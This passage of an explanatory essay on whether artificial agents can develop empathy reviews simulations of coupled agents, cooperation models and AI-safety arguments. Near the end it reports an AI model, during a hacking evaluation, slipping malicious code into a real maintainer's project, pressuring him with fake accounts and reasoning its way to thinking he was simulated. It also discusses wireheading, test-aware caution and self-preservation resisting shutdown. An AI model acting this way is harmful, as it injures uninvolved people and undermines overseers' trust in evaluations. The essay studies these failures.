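4. It calculates the partner's drive from this estimate and adds it, multiplied by w, to its own.

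Rats may learn in a similar way, if Carrillo and colleagues are right that a rat in pain hears its own squeals and so learns to respond to another rat's.

Yoshida and Man tested this in a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner at the other. The agent had to fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a piece of food. The set point was 0, and the run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

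| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the display | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never gets food reaches −1 after about 333 steps. When agents only saw their partner's need, the partner survived about 350 steps, so these agents hardly helped. Coupled agents kept their partners alive about six times as long. Those that also saw the need may have done better still, but the confidence intervals overlap.

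Some agents with an untrained decoder also kept their partners alive, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. They suggest this may be because energy varied continuously in this task. Even a random decoder's estimate changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs it may have changed in roughly the right direction.

The method works because both agents display their energy levels in the same way. If a partner's low-energy display looked like the agent's own high-energy display, the agent would conclude that a starving partner was well fed. People make a similar mistake when they read a chimpanzee's bared-teeth grin as a smile, because the grin usually signals fear or submission.

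*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an earlier design with the same weakness. The agent imagines swapping places with another agent and uses its own past experience to estimate how good that position would be. A "selfishness" setting determines how much this estimate counts. The design assumes that the same things are good or bad for both agents, which is often true of physical harm but much less so of rewards that depend on an agent's particular task.

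*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) notes that an agent can form beliefs about another much more easily if it assumes "you are like me", because it can use its model of itself as a model of the other. If the other works differently, the agent has to learn how. It could try to learn this by watching what happens to a partner after each display, such as whether the partner collapses or recovers. But it would have to see partners in serious trouble before it could learn to recognise the signs.

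### Cutting the connection

Learned behaviour is hard to analyse, so *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) uses a simpler agent that plans ahead but does not learn. The agent predicts how each course of action would affect its own internal state and picks the one with the best score. The coupling strength, λ, sets how much the partner's shortage of energy adds to the agent's own distress.

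In a one-step version of the food-sharing task, the agent starts with 0.55 units of energy and its partner with 0.20. The agent switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. An agent that eats ends with 0.79 units and leaves its partner with 0.19, while one that passes ends with 0.54 and leaves its partner with 0.44. Compared with eating, passing leaves the agent with 0.25 units less and its partner with 0.25 more, so the partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as the agent's own. The threshold was 0.1 in the worked step because passing food took less of the agent's energy there.

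Sanyal also tested the agent in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. Uncoupled agents fetched the food and ate it, even when they had access to the partner's state. Coupled agents carried the food past the hazard and handed it over at the ninth step. Their partners ended with 0.27 units of energy instead of 0.02, and they themselves ended with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

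When Sanyal then cut the coupling or gave the agent false information about its partner's energy, the agent stopped helping in both tasks. A sham intervention that left the coupling intact made no difference. Helping in this agent therefore depends on accurate information about the partner reaching the agent's own regulation. Biologists can rarely show this so clearly in animals, because a drug that blocks one animal's response to another usually has other effects.

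Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. When living and moving used little energy, agents in the corridor helped at every coupling strength tested from 0.25 upwards. When Sanyal raised this energy use to a medium or high level, they did not help at any strength up to 1. Sanyal concludes that success also depends on how much energy the agents need and how much time they have. Similarly, in Preston's model of human rescues, the observer must expect to be able to help in time.

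### Caring without sharing a state

Yoshida and Man's agents and Sanyal's are in a worse state when their partner is. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, left this out and modelled only concern. Their agents follow *active inference*, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Each option gets a score called expected free energy, G, and lower is better:

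G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

λ is the share of the total weight given to the other agent. At 0 the agent considers only itself, at 0.5 it weighs both equally, and at 1 it considers only the other. In the simplest version, G(self) and G(other) are the two agents' expected payoffs with the sign reversed. When the agent is also learning about its partner, the score includes the value of what it would learn.

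The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate. Cooperating gives both of them 3, which is worth 3 to the agent whatever λ is. Defecting gives the agent 5 and the partner nothing, which is worth 5(1 − λ) to the agent, so it should cooperate if λ is above 0.4. The simulations roughly matched this. When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. Albarracin and colleagues calculate that cooperation rises most steeply at about 0.45.

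Predicting the partner was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents that learned to predict each other but had λ = 0 never settled into cooperation, and both defected in 96% of rounds. With the same ability to predict and λ = 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. This matches Yoshida and Man's finding that agents do not help just because they can see a partner's need. But Albarracin and colleagues' agents do not share a state with their partner, so artificial agents can cooperate without anything like emotional contagion, as long as they give weight to their partner's outcome when they choose.

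This concern makes the agents easy to exploit. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.6 expects its partner to defect. Cooperating gives the agent nothing and the partner 5, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the agent. Defecting gives each of them 1, which is worth only 1, so the agent cooperates. In the simulations, such agents predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and earned about 5 points less per round than their partner.

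Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner does not reciprocate, but they have not yet built this. It would protect the agent but make its concern depend on what it gets back. A parent with this kind of concern would soon stop caring for its newborn, because the newborn does not reciprocate.

Cooperation can also come from foresight. Against a partner that copied their previous move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they considered only the current round, and 95% when they planned two rounds ahead. Cooperating now made the partner likely to cooperate next time. As with grooming, cooperation alone does not show how much an agent's evaluation depends on its partner's welfare.

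### Is coupling just a reward for the partner's welfare?

A sceptic could say that these agents help because their designers rewarded them for helping and called the reward empathy. The algebra supports this for Yoshida and Man's agents. Each agent's reward is proportional to the fall in its own drive plus w times the fall in its partner's. An agent with an explicit bonus for reducing its partner's drive would have exactly the same reward. Yoshida and Man themselves describe the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024).

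Sanyal rejects this description of the corridor agent. Its planner scores only the agent's own predicted state, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress affects the agent before planning, by disturbing how it regulates its own energy. Removing this connection stops the agent from helping, even though the planner is unchanged.

But removing a bonus for the partner's welfare would also stop the helping, so this experiment does not distinguish the two. One of the four quantities in the agent's score is its "body-budget error", which Sanyal defines as the agent's own shortage plus λ times its partner's. This error has a weight of −0.4, so at λ = 0.95 each unit of the partner's shortage lowers the score by 0.38, just as a term for the partner's welfare would.

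Sanyal's reply is partly right. The partner's distress also changes the agent's estimate of its own energy, and the effects carry over into its later states. A separate bonus for the partner's welfare could not do this. If nothing the agent does can affect its partner, the bonus adds the same amount to every option and cannot change the agent's choice. Researchers could therefore test whether the coupling is more than a bonus by putting a hungry partner permanently out of reach and checking whether the agent feeds itself differently.

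What we call the coupling matters less for the biological account. An animal that finds its partner's distress unpleasant also has something like a penalty built in, and natural selection or experience must have put it there. The simulations show what such a penalty can do once it exists, but not that grooming, sharing food or rearing young could produce it, because the designers put it in by hand. Albarracin and colleagues, who also chose the value of λ themselves, acknowledge the same limit.

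### Quieting the signal

A coupled agent could also reduce its distress without meeting its partner's need, which is the problem of personal distress again. *Social drives 1*, an essay on human social motives, argues that people do this. If another's suffering is unpleasant to them, they have a reason to relieve it, but also to look away, to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine.

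Suppose the food-sharing task had a switch that permanently made the partner's display show it as well fed, and that pressing it took one step, like passing food. An agent that reads its partner's display would get the same immediate relief from either action. But it would soon have to pass food again, whereas pressing the switch once would let it eat at every later step while its partner starved. Raising w would not prevent this, because it would increase the reward for hiding the partner's need as much as the reward for meeting it.

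Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this. *Wireheading* means interfering with the measurement that determines one's reward instead of doing the task. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, interfering always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most 0.8. An agent that works honestly for one step then loses at least 0.2, however much it values the future, so its best policy is always to interfere. Africa and Ting also trained two small language models using rewards set by the models' own grades for their work. On a summarising task, one model's rewards rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05.

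The agents in the helping simulations could not cheat in this way. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the coupling used the partner's true energy, so only food could reduce the partner's drive. In the later ones, the agent trained its decoder only to match its own energy, not to increase its reward, and it could not change its partner's display. A physical robot would have to rely on displays and other signs, and might find ways to alter them. Partners could also exploit this reliance. *Social drives 1* points out that anyone who can fake their feelings can manipulate someone who cares how others feel.

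Even a perfect reading of the partner's state would not entirely remove the problem. *Social drives 1* notes that sympathy gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. An agent that treats a low drive as all that is good for its partner could similarly override its partner's wishes.

Albarracin and colleagues' design is less exposed to this kind of cheating because their agent predicts its partner's payoff from the rules of the game, not from how the partner looks. A switch that changed only the partner's display would not change that prediction, so the agent would have no reason to press it. The agent would still do the wrong thing if its model of what is good for its partner were mistaken.

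This is close to the difference between personal distress and concern. A distressed agent evaluates its own state, which the switch would improve, while a concerned agent evaluates what will happen to its partner. None of these simulations gave the agent a switch or any other way to stop registering its partner's need. Adding one would create an artificial version of Batson's escape test. If the agent left the switch alone and kept carrying food, it would be doing more than relieving its own distress.

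## Do the conditions that produced benevolence in animals hold for AI?

Yoshida and Man's agents helped because their designers tied each agent's state to its partner's. Developers do not normally build such a tie into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If these models care about people at all, that concern must have come from training.

That training has two main stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it by people. Developers then give it questions and tasks, and reward the outputs that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. Neither stage closely resembles the conditions under which animals came to help each other:

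| Condition in animals | Language models today |
|---|---|
| Relatedness | They share no genes with people |
| Shared fate | Harm to a user does not harm the model, though it may lower the model's ratings |
| Repeated exchange between partners of similar power | Many conversations start afresh, and the model needs nothing that the user has |
| Helpless young | They have none to look after |
| Similar bodies | They have no body, but they learn from what people write about theirs |

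### Ratings in place of a shared fate

Hamilton's rule does not obviously apply to a model and its users. If anything, a model has more in common with its copies and successors than with people.

Ratings give AI and people something closer to a shared fate, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns good ratings. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks regards this as a kind of natural selection, because models vary, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and companies keep those that beat the competition. He expects this process to produce selfish AI, since natural selection tends to favour selfishness.

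In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) describes a reply he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and that most dogs are friendly because people decide which ones breed. Developers similarly retrain chatbots that behave dangerously. Boudry thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that AI would become dangerously selfish if people let systems compete and reproduce without control.

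The comparison with dogs is a good reason to doubt that competition between companies must produce selfish models, but a weaker reason to expect benevolent ones, because breeders and raters can select only for what they notice. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that people can act "only on external and visible characters".

Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task, and the only method it has found harms a bystander. Raters take away 5 points if they notice the harm. If they notice it one time in ten, the method still earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average, so training strengthens it. Training would discourage the method only if raters noticed the harm more than one time in five. Even then, a model that cared about bystanders and one that only avoided visible harm would earn the same ratings whenever the raters were watching.

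### Exchange between unequal partners

Vampire bats that start as strangers become partners over months of grooming and feeding each other. A language model's network usually stays the same while it talks to people, so a long acquaintance changes only the text it can look back on. Some chatbots keep notes about their users, which could help them recognise what a particular person needs. But the notes wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot care about that person, just as a doctor's notes don't make the doctor fond of a patient.

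Reciprocity also requires each side to have something the other wants. A bat that is fed when hungry can share a meal in return later, but a user cannot feed or groom a model. Developers can withdraw a model that behaves badly, which gives people some power over it. If AI systems become much more capable than people, they may have even less to gain from cooperating with us, and we may find it harder to withdraw them.

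### Hinton's AI mothers

Parental care does not depend on equal power, which may be why the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton chose it as a model for AI. Fortune (2025) reported his proposal that companies should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it protects people as a mother protects her baby. In remarks reported by CNN and quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he calls a mother and her baby the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

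Hinton has kept returning to the idea. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio interview in February 2026, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that he argued for it again around the time of a New York conference that spring and started a dispute with cognitive scientists.

Hinton expects intelligent agents to seek control and try to stay alive, whatever else they want. But an AI mother that wanted people to live would not want to lose its maternal instinct, because people would then be more likely to die. This is a good argument that the instinct might last once an AI had it, but it does not explain how to give an AI the instinct, and Hinton has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to do this technically. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control the mother.

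Animal mothers also differ in whom they care for. A ewe rejects other ewes' lambs, and an AI with her instinct might protect its owner and ignore everyone else. A mother rat retrieves other rats' pups as well as her own. An AI with that instinct would care for more people, but might be satisfied with just gathering them in one place.

A good mother also overrules her baby, because the baby cannot judge what is good for it, but adults usually can judge this for themselves. According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". This would be reassuring if we were sure that the AI was a good mother, but if its idea of what is good for us were slightly wrong, we would want to be able to remove it.

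### Would a vulnerable body help?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) think AI lacks something more basic than a maternal instinct, namely anything of its own to lose. In *Science Robotics*, they argue that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising feelings and performing sympathy. A human sociopath can do both and still harm people. They conclude that safe robots need to be vulnerable and fully empathic.

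In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the group, explains the idea to Crable. A machine would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. To be empathic, it would also have to plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

Crable describes some evidence that performance is not enough. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, found it easy to prompt chatbots to take on psychopathic or manipulative personalities, but when she prompted them to be very caring, they became "kind of neutral". However, these chatbots had already been through safety training, so they may have had less room to become more caring.

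In two sets of simulations, vulnerability was neither sufficient nor necessary for helping. All of Yoshida and Man's agents were vulnerable, in the sense that their energy could run out, but those without coupling rarely helped. Albarracin and colleagues' agents cooperated without having a body to keep in balance.

Vulnerability could also make an AI more dangerous, because an agent that tries to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off. Boudry thinks AI should not have "even a hint of a self-preservation instinct", which is almost the opposite of what Damasio proposes. The two views might be reconciled if the machine gave far more weight to harm to others than to itself, but then its own vulnerability would serve mainly to help it understand theirs.

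Giving a machine pain could also harm the machine. *Artificial consciousness* describes work by Minoru Asada, who gave a robot a simulated pain system so that it might share others' pain. It also reports a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. If artificial pain produced concern for others only when the machine really felt it, making AI kind would require making it capable of suffering.

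### Using oneself as a model of others

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that empathy might arise in AI without anyone designing it. He thinks people feel for others, including animals, because they model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, which is most efficient. An AI that was itself sentient might do the same, he said, so it could be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so such a system might give people little weight. Sutskever accepted that caring about sentient life might not be the best goal.

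Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, start from nearly the same account of empathy and draw the opposite conclusion. They set it out in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors needed to predict each other, to tell friends from those who might betray them.
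2. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template.
3. Imagining another's state with one's own brain is not sealed off from one's own feelings, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.
4. Evolution used rough shortcuts like this because our ancestors could not yet reason their way to the same results. Friendship, family love and romantic love therefore blurred into a general kindness.
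5. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and no pain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.
6. Training is therefore unlikely to produce kindness by the same route.

To show that kindness might easily not have evolved, they imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might help each relative in exact proportion to relatedness and make explicit bargains with everyone else, without ever feeling warmth towards a stranger. In the earlier example of the crying siblings, these aliens would never help the wrong caller.

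Empathy was probably less accidental than the first steps of the argument suggest. Mice catch pain from their cagemates and zebrafish catch fear, so contagion probably did not begin with social competition among apes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that its roots may be much older than primates. Concern may also have grown out of parental care, which many animals provide. But this mostly affects how often kindness should evolve in animals. Mice and fish have bodies and can use their own fear as a guide to another's, so they do not show what happens in a system with no body and no such guide.

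The fifth step matters most, and it applies less neatly to language models than to an AI that learns without human data. A language model is first trained to predict people. When developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, it presumably builds that character largely from what it has learned about human characters. It may therefore use its models of others to form something like a self, whereas people use a model of themselves to understand others. In either case, the model of the self could overlap with the models of others.

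This kind of overlap might still not lead to concern for others. A model needs to represent pain to predict that someone who stubs a toe will swear, but nothing has to go badly for the model when it represents that pain. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that one cannot just raise an AI like a child, because human culture affected human brains and might affect another kind of mind quite differently.

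Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting human feelings in an AI to expecting blood in a robot arm. Human arms need blood only because of how they evolved, and a metal arm can lift things without it. By the same reasoning, an AI might be able to care about people without wincing at their pain. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is possible in theory, but that developers do not know how to achieve it reliably and may not get enough chances to learn from failure.

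### Byrnes's attempt to copy human social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who wrote *Social drives 1*, agrees that kindness will not appear by itself in an AI that learns by trial and error. But he thinks people have it partly because of inborn brain circuits, which researchers could work out and imitate. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches how one such circuit might work:

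1. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce inborn reactions to events like injury.
2. Other parts learn to predict these reactions from whatever the person is thinking about.
3. Because the thought of another's injury resembles the thought of one's own, it sets off a faint version of the same prediction.
4. The older parts detect that this happened while the person was thinking about somebody else, and respond with a reward or a penalty.
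5. The response depends on the relationship. A friend's pain is unpleasant, while an enemy's may be enjoyable.

This proposal is more specific than a call for maternal instincts, since it describes what a designer would have to build. It would also answer Yudkowsky and Soares's point that training does not repeat human ancestry, because a designer could supply what ancestry supplied. But nobody has established that the brain works this way. Copying the last step unchanged would also be dangerous, because an AI that came to regard someone as an enemy would have a reason to hurt them. Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, so his proposal does not transfer easily to language models.

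### Making self and other more alike

Developers can also try to create the overlap directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues adjusted three language models so that each model's internal activity was more similar between prompts about itself and nearly identical prompts about somebody else.

In the main test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter, and the model knows which one holds the valuable object. Before the adjustment, the smallest model misled him 73.6% of the time and the two larger ones always did. Afterwards, the smallest misled him 17.2% of the time, and the larger two 9.3% and 2.7%.

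This shows that the overlap affects behaviour, but honesty with a burglar is an odd sign of benevolence, since the owner of the valuable object loses it. The models may also have started to answer as if they were the ones looking for the object, which would reduce deception without making the burglar's welfare matter to them. Concern requires an agent to distinguish its own state from another's, so too much overlap could interfere with concern.

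Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for overlap that arises without such an adjustment. He trained very small networks to play a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, lose energy as they cross rough ground. A character that runs out of energy gets stuck, which soon holds up the other. Frog can give up 1 unit of energy to give Toad 2. The networks controlled Frog and learned from about six million game positions, each labelled with the best move.

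In one network with two layers of 17 units, four units in the first layer responded to distress in either character. The average activity of one of them was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was, 0.039 when Toad was and 0.129 when both were. Wyrick then traced which moves these units led to, through three units in the second layer:

| Main input to the second-layer unit | Move it favours |
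|---|---|
| Units that respond to either character's distress | Leap ahead, which gets Frog past the rough ground |
| Units that tell Toad's distress from Frog's | Help Toad |
| Both kinds | Help Toad |

The path that relied almost entirely on shared responses led Frog to save itself, while both paths to helping used units that distinguished between the two characters. This contrast fits the difference between personal distress and concern, and Frog's response resembles that of the rodents that avoided a frightened companion.

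However, the network is far too simple to settle much. The game marks distress with the same number for both characters, so a unit that detects this number will look like a mirror neuron. Frog helps because the network was trained on labels that specify when to help. In one training run that Wyrick plots, the shared responses peaked early and then weakened as the network got better at the game. If Sutskever is right that using the same circuits is the most efficient solution, one might have expected the shared responses to last.

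### Knowing that an act is harmful

Large language models can describe harm far better than Wyrick's network can, so testing whether their knowledge affects their behaviour is easier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to slip malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

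*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode in a simulation that could not affect anyone. In long tasks like this one, the model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers expanded this summary with up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

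With about four additions, the model usually said, when the researchers asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it carry on working, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

A version of this experiment tested seven models from two companies. All seven consistently answered that the attack would do harm, but six often attacked anyway.

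However, Mythos 5 may not have used its knowledge while it was working. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found were for thinking the maintainer was not real. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in the service of finishing the task. People do something similar when they persuade themselves that someone who is suffering is fine.

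The experiment therefore shows that a model can recognise harm when asked about it and still act without taking it into account. It does not show that the model understood the harm when it attacked and was indifferent to it. Telling the model about the person had no measurable effect on how often it attacked, while telling it not to attack prevented most attacks. In this respect the model resembles Kitcher's hunter, who shares because of a rule and gives little weight to the other person's hunger.

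Not all models behave this way. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while six other models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models mostly gave harm or the limits of the task as their reason for stopping, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. But the later models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which may be the only reason they were careful.

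People who care about others can also fail to help when they are absorbed in a task. John Darley and Daniel Batson reported in 1973 that 63% of theology students with time to spare helped a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Many of the students who hurried past would probably have stopped on another day, so they were not necessarily incapable of benevolence. To show that a language model that sometimes fails to help is also capable of benevolence, researchers would have to find situations in which it helps someone when no instruction or expected rating favours helping.

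Researchers could give a model two ways to finish a task, one of which harms a stranger, with no rule forbidding the harm. If the two ways were equally easy, even slight concern for the stranger should lead the model to choose the harmless one. The researchers could then make the harmless way gradually slower and see how much extra work the model will do to spare the stranger. They would have to hide the purpose of the test well, because a model that recognised it might do the extra work only to pass.
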